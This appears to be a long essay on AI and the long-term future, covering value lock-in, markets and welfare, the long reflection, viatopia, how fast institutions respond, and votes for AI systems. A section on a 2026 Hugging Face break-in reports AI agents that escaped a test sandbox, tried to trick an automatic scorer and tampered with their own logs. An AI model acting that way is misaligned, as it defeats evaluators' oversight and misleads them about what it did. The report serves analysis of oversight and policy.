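In late 2026, China's best AI models trail the best American ones by only months. Davidson points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He thinks a leader would need to work to prevent copying, and American limits on chip exports to China are an early example of that effort. He adds that China could still end up ahead if advanced AI requires an enormous expansion of industry.

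A lead of a few months can be trivial or decisive, depending on how growth behaves. Suppose two economies follow the accelerating path in Davidson's model, with one always three months behind. When the leader is *r* months from the point where the formula breaks down, its output is (*r* + 3) / *r* times its rival's. The leader's output is therefore 5 per cent higher five years before that point and four times as large one month before it. If both economies instead grow steadily by 3 per cent a year, the output of the one three months ahead stays about 0.7 per cent higher.

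## How much depends on getting values right, and whether to pause for it

If the first people to settle other stars could keep control of them indefinitely, the far future might depend heavily on what those people valued. Goldstein and Salib think values matter less than many longtermists fear. A baker who cares only about money still has to bake bread that customers want, and a selfish politician still has to win votes. Goldstein and Salib therefore give moral progress only a small part in their case for liberalism. They suggest that even a world whose values never changed could be as good as any that people can expect to reach, as long as its inhabitants traded in efficient markets under a well-run democracy.

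### What markets count as welfare

This claim depends on what makes a life go well. According to preference theories, people are better off when they get what they want. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter. On objective-list theories, goods such as friendship, knowledge and freedom benefit even someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

The welfare theorems concern preferences. If a woman pays $60 for a computer game, economists infer that she wanted it more than anything else she could have bought for $60, but they learn nothing about how much she enjoys it. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post about why people are not ready to make irreversible choices, notes that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may want to close a door exactly ten times and get no pleasure from doing so. The table shows how the three theories can disagree.

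| Case | Satisfied preferences | Pleasure | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player keeps paying for a game she no longer enjoys | She benefits | She does not | She probably does not |
| A man chooses a drug that makes him blissful and ends his interest in other people | He benefits | He benefits | He is probably worse off |
| A digital servant wants only to obey, and enjoys it | It benefits | It benefits | It may be badly off, because it is not free |

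Goldstein and Salib accept that value lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consisted of pleasure or objective goods, because markets could then become very efficient at supplying people with things that did little for their welfare.

Some fixed values would cause trouble even on a preference theory. If everyone's strongest wish were to own the tallest tower in the city, only one person at a time could be satisfied, however much the economy grew. A tax on towers would stop people from wasting money on building ever taller ones, but everyone else's wish would still be unmet.

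### Beings without money or votes

Markets respond to a preference only if somebody can pay to satisfy it. Suppose a slave owner would free a woman for $1,000. She wants her freedom far more than he wants the money, but she owns nothing and her future earnings belong to him, so she can't pay him or borrow the money. Leaving her enslaved is Pareto efficient, because freeing her without compensation would make the owner worse off. If the law had given her the right to her own labour from the start, she might have refused to sell it for $1 million.

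Liberals can answer that slavery violates the individual rights that liberal institutions include, but somebody has to decide who has those rights. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and no enslaved person could vote for its members. A large revolt in Jamaica had alarmed Parliament, and many Britons who stood to gain nothing from abolition had petitioned it. Abolition therefore depended partly on enslaved people's resistance and partly on other people's values.

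Farmed animals cannot organise resistance. In their Forethought essay on moral convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and grew during the same century that democracy spread and incomes rose. Voters sometimes act for animals, as when the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, but only because enough people care.

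Digital minds could be even worse off, if they turn out to have welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine companies designing them never to complain, and even to enjoy their servitude. Goldstein and Salib favour legal rights for AI systems that have their own goals, mainly to give those systems a reason to behave well. That argument does not apply to systems that would behave well without rights.

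A minority who cared about digital minds might pay owners to treat them better. Suppose digital workers produce an output of 100, and decent conditions for them cost 1. If the people who care receive 5 of the 100, they can cover the cost with a fifth of their income. If decent conditions cost 20, they cannot afford them. Paying might also encourage owners to threaten mistreatment to get more money.

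Goldstein and Salib want the future to contain many more beings than the present, but beings who do not exist yet have no money. Selfish people would create new minds as workers or companions, but would have no reason to fill a galaxy with happy strangers. The future Goldstein and Salib want therefore seems to require some people who care about more than their own lives.

### Whether good futures need people who care

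In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that good futures require at least some powerful agents who care about good things, an assumption that Goldstein and Salib explicitly reject. Carlsmith admits that it is not obvious, but defends it when asked about markets. Markets respond to demand in proportion to the money behind it, so if unconscious machines that want only staples and paper clips own most of the wealth, factories will serve them efficiently without producing any joy or friendship. This would be a success only if an unconscious machine's satisfied preferences count as welfare.

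Carlsmith separates work from the values it serves. If a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but her love for them is the reason for it. Similarly, AI systems could do nearly all the world's work in service of human values. Carlsmith thinks human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, so he focuses on whether good values could survive competition with other values.

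Some competition hurts everyone involved, as an arms race does, and the rivals can agree to stop. Carlsmith worries more about rivals who want only to grow, whose values he calls "locust-like". When they reached a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would have to save some of it and might fall behind. The locust-like rivals would have no reason to agree to slow down, because they would already be doing what they most wanted. Agents who refuse to lie or cause suffering could also lose to agents who are willing to.

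How much this matters depends partly on whether settlers can defend what they hold. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that they could, and estimates that ignoring the locusts completely would reduce the future's value by around 20 per cent. Carlsmith adds that even a future full of locusts might not be worthless, since any mind clever enough to build spaceships may also be conscious.

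Carlsmith's remedy is to limit certain kinds of competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create such minds. He calls the control this would require "scary", because it could end in tyranny or stagnation. When an audience member said this sounded like the limits liberal democracies already place on capitalism, he replied that he was not departing far from that view. He disagrees with Goldstein and Salib mainly about how much we can infer from the past. He thinks a century of success for liberal economies is too little evidence about which political systems would win a much longer contest.

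### Goods that everyone values a little

People may not have to care very much. In Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor's example of a million galaxy owners, everyone gained by switching together to something they all liked a little. A second example, in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, makes it possible to work out how many people have to agree. In it, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. Each person's satisfaction is

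√*b* + 0.025*c* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *b* is what they spend on their own basic needs, *c* is what they spend on simulated copies of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on something they all value, such as new civilisations of happy people.

An extra dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, which is five billion times as much as an extra dollar spent on the shared good. But if all 10 billion people agree to give whenever one of them gives, each person's dollar brings $10 billion to the shared good and adds 0.05.

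| Who decides | Basic needs | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator with all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people each value copies of themselves five billion times as much as a shared good, they will spend nothing on the shared good when they decide separately and 99 per cent of their money on it when they decide together. An agreement among only four billion of them would not be enough to change their spending, because each dollar would add less value through the shared good (0.02) than through copies (0.025).

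This result supports Goldstein and Salib's position, because it describes how fairly selfish people could produce a good future through voting and taxes. It also supports Carlsmith's, because enough people, more than five billion in this example, still have to care a little about something worth having. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that how much people care might matter less than what they have in common.

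The values people share could be disappointing. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to her own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone. She would then value an agreement with a billion compatriots ten times as much as one with all 10 billion people. Human voters might also use resources to create societies of happy humans when other kinds of mind could get much more joy from the same resources.

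The example also assumes that people give more when their money goes further. Donors today rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity is far more effective than they thought. If people set aside a fixed share for shared goods, the agreement would not lead them to raise it.

### Whether open debate improves values

If people's values matter, so does whether those values are likely to improve. Goldstein and Salib's argument about the moral hermit, who avoids unwelcome ideas and dies without followers, belongs to a long tradition. John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas all thought that liberal democracy encourages moral progress because citizens have to face other people's values to get anything done.

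Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who suspect that morality demands sacrifices have a reason not to find out, so they may avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may attend the lecture and agree with it but still give nothing.

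Better advice might not help. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people could choose AI advisers in the same way. This weakens the argument about the hermit, because someone with such advisers could trade with everyone, adopt every useful invention and still hear only moral arguments they liked.

Past progress offers some encouragement. The World Values Survey finds that as societies grow richer, they tend to put less weight on tradition and more on self-expression, and most people today regard the end of legal slavery and the spread of women's rights as great improvements. But anyone with modern values will think history has moved in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that modern values may have spread for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the outcome of wars or their usefulness in an industrial economy.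 For example, in 1890, under intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but the Church first changed its position because of that pressure, not because of debate.

A simple model shows what debate would have to achieve. Suppose that each year a share *a* of the people with a mistaken moral view adopt the correct one, while a share *b* of those with the correct view abandon it. In the long run, the share of people with the correct view is

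*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If 2 per cent of people with the mistaken view change their minds each year, and 3 per cent of those with the correct view do, only 40 per cent will hold the correct view in the long run. If more debate doubles both rates, society reaches that share sooner, but the share is still 40 per cent. To raise it, debate has to make the truth more persuasive compared with error. Debate often does this when a moral view depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that fish cannot feel pain. It may do less when people agree on the facts but care about different things.

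### The long reflection

One response to doubts about present values is to postpone irreversible choices. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then spends a long time working out what a good future would be. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it would be worth spending "many centuries" on this before locking in values or settling the stars.

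Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and that growth brings radical change. At 3 per cent a year, output after 200 years would be

1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 370

times its present level. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, so people could not spend two centuries preparing for radical change without either going through it or blocking growth. Goldstein and Salib ask whether a long reflection would require bans on AI development and space settlement. They also wonder what it would add, since liberal societies have already been debating and revising their values for centuries.

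Ord answered some of these points in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, and he calls a ban on all new technology a straw man. In the meantime, people could build narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems. He sees the reflection as a continuation of the untidy progress that philosophy, politics and religion have made over three thousand years, and he does not want to give it a formal structure. Goldstein and Salib describe liberal society in a similar way.

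This reply deals with ordinary growth over a century or two. But Ord would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years, and 3 per cent growth for a thousand years would multiply output about seven trillion times, far more than one planet could plausibly support. He calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. Waiting would mainly harm the people alive during the delay, some of whom might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

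Those people would also have to keep agreeing to wait. If a country holds an election every four years, and each election has a 1 per cent chance of producing a government that ends the ban, the ban has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 200 years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. If ten such countries all have to keep the ban, its chance of lasting 200 years is below 1 per cent. A ban that nobody could repeal would last longer, but it would take the decision away from later voters.

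Shorter delays are easier to reconcile with democracy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends postponing decisions about who governs space, trying to slow the most rapid phase of AI progress, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Legislatures could renew such measures or let them lapse.

Wei Dai doubts that time to think would be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, overconfident in their ability to do it, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status, so they might stop reflecting too early or settle on the wrong answer. Ord thinks humanity should make itself secure first and reflect afterwards, but Dai thinks it can't be secure until it has corrected most of these flaws. Ord replies that he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

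### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for an intermediate society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be (*Viatopia*, Forethought, 2026). A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep many careers open. A society could similarly aim for wealth, scientific knowledge, peace, a very low risk of catastrophe and good ways of making collective decisions, which would help it reach almost any future it might choose.

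MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks superintelligence will bring too many problems at once for the piecemeal approach to work. For example, governments may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first.

Most of his list would appeal to any liberal, and Goldstein and Salib allow that long-term liberalism may simply be one kind of viatopia. They object to his formal definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. In their example, a group that seizes power has a 20 per cent chance of achieving a future worth 50 per cent, which averages out to 10 per cent, while liberal institutions would guarantee 45 per cent. Seizing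 power is much worse on average, but it is the only course with any chance of reaching a viatopia. They are unsure which course a supporter of viatopia would recommend, or whether the answer would change if the liberal course yielded only 15 per cent.

The stipulated numbers leave out what happens if the attempt fails, which Goldstein and Salib implicitly value at zero.

| Value of the future if the seizure of power fails | Average value of attempting it |
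|---|---|
| −20% | −6% |
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 45%, because democracy survives unharmed | 46% |

Seizing power is better on average than a guaranteed 45 per cent only if failure leaves a future worth more than 43.75 per cent, so a failed coup would have to do almost no damage. It is better than a guaranteed 15 per cent if failure leaves more than 6.25 per cent. Comparing averages alone therefore gives a much weaker argument against seizing power if democracy's prospects are poor.

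The example also assumes that the plotters have good morals, but most plotters presumably believe that about themselves. If only one in four such groups is right, and the others achieve nothing of value, the chance of success falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The liberal course is not certain either, since elections can end. The example also omits gradual reform. If better laws raised the liberal society's expected value from 45 to 50 per cent, it would become a viatopia without a coup.

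Defenders of viatopia can reply that the definition describes a goal without requiring anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it regardless of the means. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) denies that people should always maximise the good "no matter what means are involved", and one of his main recommendations is to prevent autocracy after AGI. The example is a fair warning against treating 50 per cent as good enough, but MacAskill's own proposals weigh against the coup.

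### Handing the reflection to AI

An AI system might reflect on values much faster than people could. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that does millions of years of human thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. A government could force everyone to follow those conclusions, which would be illiberal. Or the system could argue for them in public like anyone else, but it might then persuade few people and change little.

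In an interview with Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, the blogger Matthew Adelstein goes further and defends handing high-stakes decisions to AI. Voters could, for example, elect AI representatives. He thinks handing over such decisions is the most likely route to a great future, because locking in present human values would be a catastrophe and drifting without a direction would be barely better.

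The system's designers would need to give it a goal, which could be to do what is objectively good or what people would want after long reflection. Adelstein leans towards the objective good and expects both goals to lead to the same result eventually. One reason to doubt this, raised by a commenter on Dai's post, is that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they learn things, such as whether they read Eastern or Western philosophy first.

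It would also be hard to tell whether the system was good at moral philosophy. People can test a forecast by waiting, but they may be unable to tell a sound philosophical argument they can't understand from a clever mistake. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed training several AI systems to reason by different rules and checking whether they agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the systems had learned from the same books. Developers might also reject answers that seemed strange to them, and so train the systems to give comfortable but mediocre ones.

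Much depends on whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to a system. Being able to do so would protect them if the system went wrong, but they might also dismiss one that had reached correct conclusions they disliked. If they could not, the handover would itself be a value lock-in, and they would have to choose the right system on the first attempt.

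## Whether institutions can adapt quickly enough

Elections, courts and markets can correct a serious mistake only if people notice the harm, find its cause and reverse it before those who benefit are able to block the reversal. Workers in industrial Britain waited decades for reform, but factory owners never gained the power to stop it for good. Goldstein and Salib need the same to be true of AI if democracy is to correct its own errors. The condition is

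*N* + *C* + *R* < *B*,

where *N* is the time people take to notice the harm, *C* the time they take to find its cause, *R* the time they take to agree on a remedy and carry it out, and *B* the time until those who benefit can block one.

### How faster AI affects each step

Rapid progress in AI makes harm harder to notice if, as Christiano fears, AI systems keep the measured results looking good. It also makes the causes of harm harder to find, because many things change at once and researchers may still be studying one model when most people have moved on to the next. Few labour rules apply to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues note, so legislators who want to slow the replacement of people have to write new ones, while companies can start replacing people at once.

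AI could speed up government too, but not every part of it equally. Suppose that a government takes 12 months to notice a problem, 12 to find the cause and 24 to pass and enforce a law, and that those who benefit need ten years to become able to block it. The government finishes with six years to spare. Now suppose that AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, but also cuts the ten years to one. Correction takes

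1.2 + 1.2 + 24 = 26.4 months,

which is more than twice the time available. If a government uses AI to notice and explain problems ten times faster but still needs two years to legislate, the whole process takes 26 months instead of 48. To finish within a year, it would have to legislate in less than ten months.

Legislation takes time partly because people have to draft it, read submissions and estimate costs, and AI can do much of that work. The rest of the time lets opponents object, courts hear appeals and voters change their minds. A government that cut out that time would also make mistakes faster. Democracies can still move quickly in an obvious emergency. In March 2020, the American president signed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. Almost everyone could see the danger, and few people stood to gain from delay.

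### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI accident of 2026 shows how long each step can take. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems when the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates in the table come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

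| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the main attack began |
|---|---|---|
| May | Activity leading up to the break-in starts | |
| 8 July | The main attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public | 13 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research groups publish reports | 49 |
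| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 84 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 131 |

Hugging Face raised the alarm about the break-in before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring tool did not flag the problem until two days later. The company has since accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

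Investigators had unusually good evidence about the cause because the research groups METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents had written out their reasoning. The transcripts showed that the agents had already found a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. Many news reports had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions, which made the misconduct harder to notice.

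OpenAI then isolated its tests more strictly and began to monitor the agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. It could do this within weeks because it controlled the tests and had little to gain from further attacks. The legal response has been slower. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

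The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so even 10,000 proven violations would cost them only $50 million in total. A court order or the loss of profits could matter much more than these penalties.

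This is fairly good evidence that institutions can respond to a dramatic accident with an identifiable victim, but much weaker evidence that they can respond to a gradual loss of influence. Such a loss might have no single victim to complain and no log to examine, and many companies would profit from it.

### Laws and promises about accidents and misuse

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models.

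| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 |

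Reporting deadlines shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it. They do not help while the company is unaware of the incident, as OpenAI was for about a week. Audits might help in that case, because they give someone else a reason to look. The penalties are also modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

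The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let officials at the Commerce Department test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Such testing could reveal a danger before it does any harm. But the White House kept its framework for reviewing models confidential, and in September a coalition asked the president to release it, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Voters cannot use secret reviews to judge how well officials are doing.

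On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

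The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Board committees will "aim" to meet by that date too, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A voluntary agreement was much quicker to reach than a law would have been, but any company can leave it without penalty.

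Congress has passed no comparable law. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, dates from June. The newsletter Transformer described three stronger proposals in early December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

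AI was a prominent issue in the US elections of November 2026, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The publication Transformer judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. People noticed a local problem, blamed a particular building and could vote on it directly. This may be much harder when an AI system has changed how a ministry makes decisions.

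### How few measures protect citizens' influence

The three state laws, the testing agreement and the accord aim mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. None of the five is designed to preserve citizens' influence over the economy, culture or the state. A company could publish an excellent safety framework, pass every audit and still sell a government AI that could replace most of its officials.

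Some of the measures help indirectly. Whistleblower protection gives employees a safer way to expose wrongdoing, but only while companies have human employees. Limiting the growth of capabilities, as in the SAFE AI Act, could give people more time to respond. General protections such as elections and independent courts still apply to AI, but they were designed for governments staffed by people.

Meanwhile, the government is adopting AI quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Basu reports that Trump also launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, on the day of the accord. Neither step takes away anyone's vote, and the website may well make government easier to use. But no rule in the accord or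 the state laws limits how many soldiers or officials a government may replace with AI, or specifies which decisions people must continue to make.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how to keep a civilisation of people and AI systems serving human interests. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

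Measurement comes first because people cannot correct a loss they have not noticed. The table lists some of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals and a difficulty each would face.

| Area | Possible measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Accounts show who receives income, not whether a person or a machine earned it |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A manager may sign a decision without having considered it |
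| Culture | Share of popular content that people created | Many works mix human and AI contributions |
| Culture | Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Surveys depend on what people will admit |
| State | Complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can follow them | A short law can leave the details to software |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces | Governments may keep the most important uses secret |

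Several of these measures could mislead in the same way. If a government rewarded companies for keeping people in charge of decisions, companies could hire people to approve whatever the AI recommended. Inspectors could test for this by checking how often these people overrule the AI and whether they catch planted errors.

A measure also needs a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question where the tipping points are beyond which people's influence is critically weakened. Until someone answers it, a legislature could set cautious thresholds of its own. For example, it could decide now that if AI systems came to run more than a tenth of police operations, any further expansion would need a new vote. Agreeing on the response in advance would shorten *R*, and fewer people would have an interest in opposing it now than later.

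Measures to limit AI's influence include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth such a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it.

Suppose that human oversight costs a company $10 million a year, and the fine for operating without it is $50 million. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the expected fine is only $5 million, so a company that cares only about profit will break the rule. Inspectors would have to catch more than one in five to make complying cheaper than breaking the rule. If faster AI raised the cost of oversight to $60 million, no inspection rate would be high enough without a larger fine.

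Remedies that strengthen people's influence avoid some of this conflict because they are meant to make people more capable, not to hold AI back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent. Delegates could attend thousands of negotiations that no citizen has time for, but they could also become another group of advisers that people cannot check. Their value therefore depends on whether citizens can understand what a delegate has agreed to and withdraw its authority.

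The last kind of remedy is still a research question. Every AI system might follow its instructions while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want, just as every driver can obey the traffic laws and still end up in a jam. Kulveit and colleagues propose a new field, "ecosystem alignment", to study this problem, and suggest drawing on ecology, economics and the study of complex systems.

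### Why one vote per AI would fail

AI systems with their own goals might one day have a claim to take part in politics. Goldstein and Salib use this as their main example of how liberal institutions would need to change. They think markets could absorb AI systems fairly easily. The law can punish a person for the misconduct of an AI system that acts for them, and it can give legal rights and duties to systems with their own goals, provided it can tell those systems apart.

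Voting is harder to adapt to AI systems because someone who runs a system can copy it in moments and may be able to choose its politics. Raising a child, by contrast, takes many years, and parents have little control over how the child will vote.

Suppose that 150 million people vote and one side is losing by 55 per cent to 45. The gap is 15 million votes. If a copy costs $100 to create and register, a rich supporter could close the gap for

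15 million × $100 = $1.5 billion.

If every AI system had a vote and each copy cost $100, someone could reverse a ten-point defeat among 150 million voters for about $1.5 billion. The price would fall as computing became cheaper. Even if nobody tried to buy an election, AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. Elected leaders would then have little reason to provide what most people want.

### Goldstein and Salib's options

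Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that exist only to serve a particular person, because each would duplicate that person's vote. This rule is sensible if officials can identify such systems. But an owner could train a system to insist that its opinions were its own, and officials would need some way to check whether that was true.

A law could instead limit all AI votes together to a fixed share of the total. If that share is *c* and every AI system votes the same way, the AI systems can overturn any human majority smaller than

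1 / (2(1 − *c*)).

If AI votes count for at most 10 per cent of the total, a united AI bloc can overturn a human majority of up to about 55.6 per cent. At 20 per cent, it can overturn one of up to 62.5 per cent. A cap protects large human majorities but could still let AI systems decide most close elections. People would also still have a reason to copy AI systems, since copies could win them a larger share of the capped vote. If a million independent AI systems already shared that vote, someone who added nine million copies would control 90 per cent of it.

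Limits on copying deal with that directly. Goldstein and Salib mention restricting how many new AI systems anyone may create, or requiring some random variation in their political views. Random variation would remove most of the gain from buying votes, because if 15 million new voters each chose between two parties at random, the typical gap between the parties would be about 4,000 votes. But the rule would be hard to enforce on servers in other countries, and a manufacturer might make the variation superficial.

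They also suggest that every new AI system could have basic liberal values built in. This might protect elections, but it would fix part of future voters' outlook in advance. That is a small version of the value lock-in MacAskill fears when parents choose their children's morality.

### Which rules should be hard to change

Goldstein and Salib argue that many of these rules should go into constitutions so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal them. The US Constitution restrains majorities by giving small states as many Senate votes as large ones, and its Bill of Rights puts some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. Goldstein and Salib expect all parties to prefer rules against manufacturing votes if a contest to manufacture them would be expensive and uncertain and could destroy democracy. The parties are most likely to agree before anyone knows who would win.

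A simple procedure can make a constitutional rule much harder to repeal. In Sweden, parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Suppose each election has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a majority that would allow vote-buying. If one such majority could repeal a ban on vote-buying, the ban would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 elections. If repeal required two such majorities in a row, the chance would be about 96 per cent.

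Entrenchment would protect a bad rule just as well as a good one, so it is itself a mild form of lock-in. It makes most sense for rules that people need in order to correct later mistakes, and that would do only repairable harm if they turned out to be wrong. Rules requiring regular elections and honest vote counts clearly qualify, as does a rule that no single leader may command all automated forces.

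Detailed technical rules should be easy to change. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a threshold like that could be out of date within a few years. Legislatures should also be able to adjust tax rates and audit procedures easily, since nobody yet knows which will work.

Giving AI systems the vote is a special case because it may be very hard to undo. A parliament that refuses them the vote can grant it later, but if it grants the vote and AI voters become the majority, human voters may never again have enough votes to reverse the decision. This is a strong reason to require broad agreement before creating a large new class of voters.

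The same requirement could be very unjust if AI systems turn out to have wellbeing, a question Goldstein and Salib leave open. Human voters would then have denied most of the population an equal say, and they would benefit from keeping the rule. A constitution could reduce this danger by entrenching a duty to reconsider the rule every ten years, using public evidence about AI wellbeing, while leaving the size of any cap to ordinary law. AI systems that could not yet vote could be allowed to argue their case in these reviews, just as women campaigned for suffrage before they could vote.
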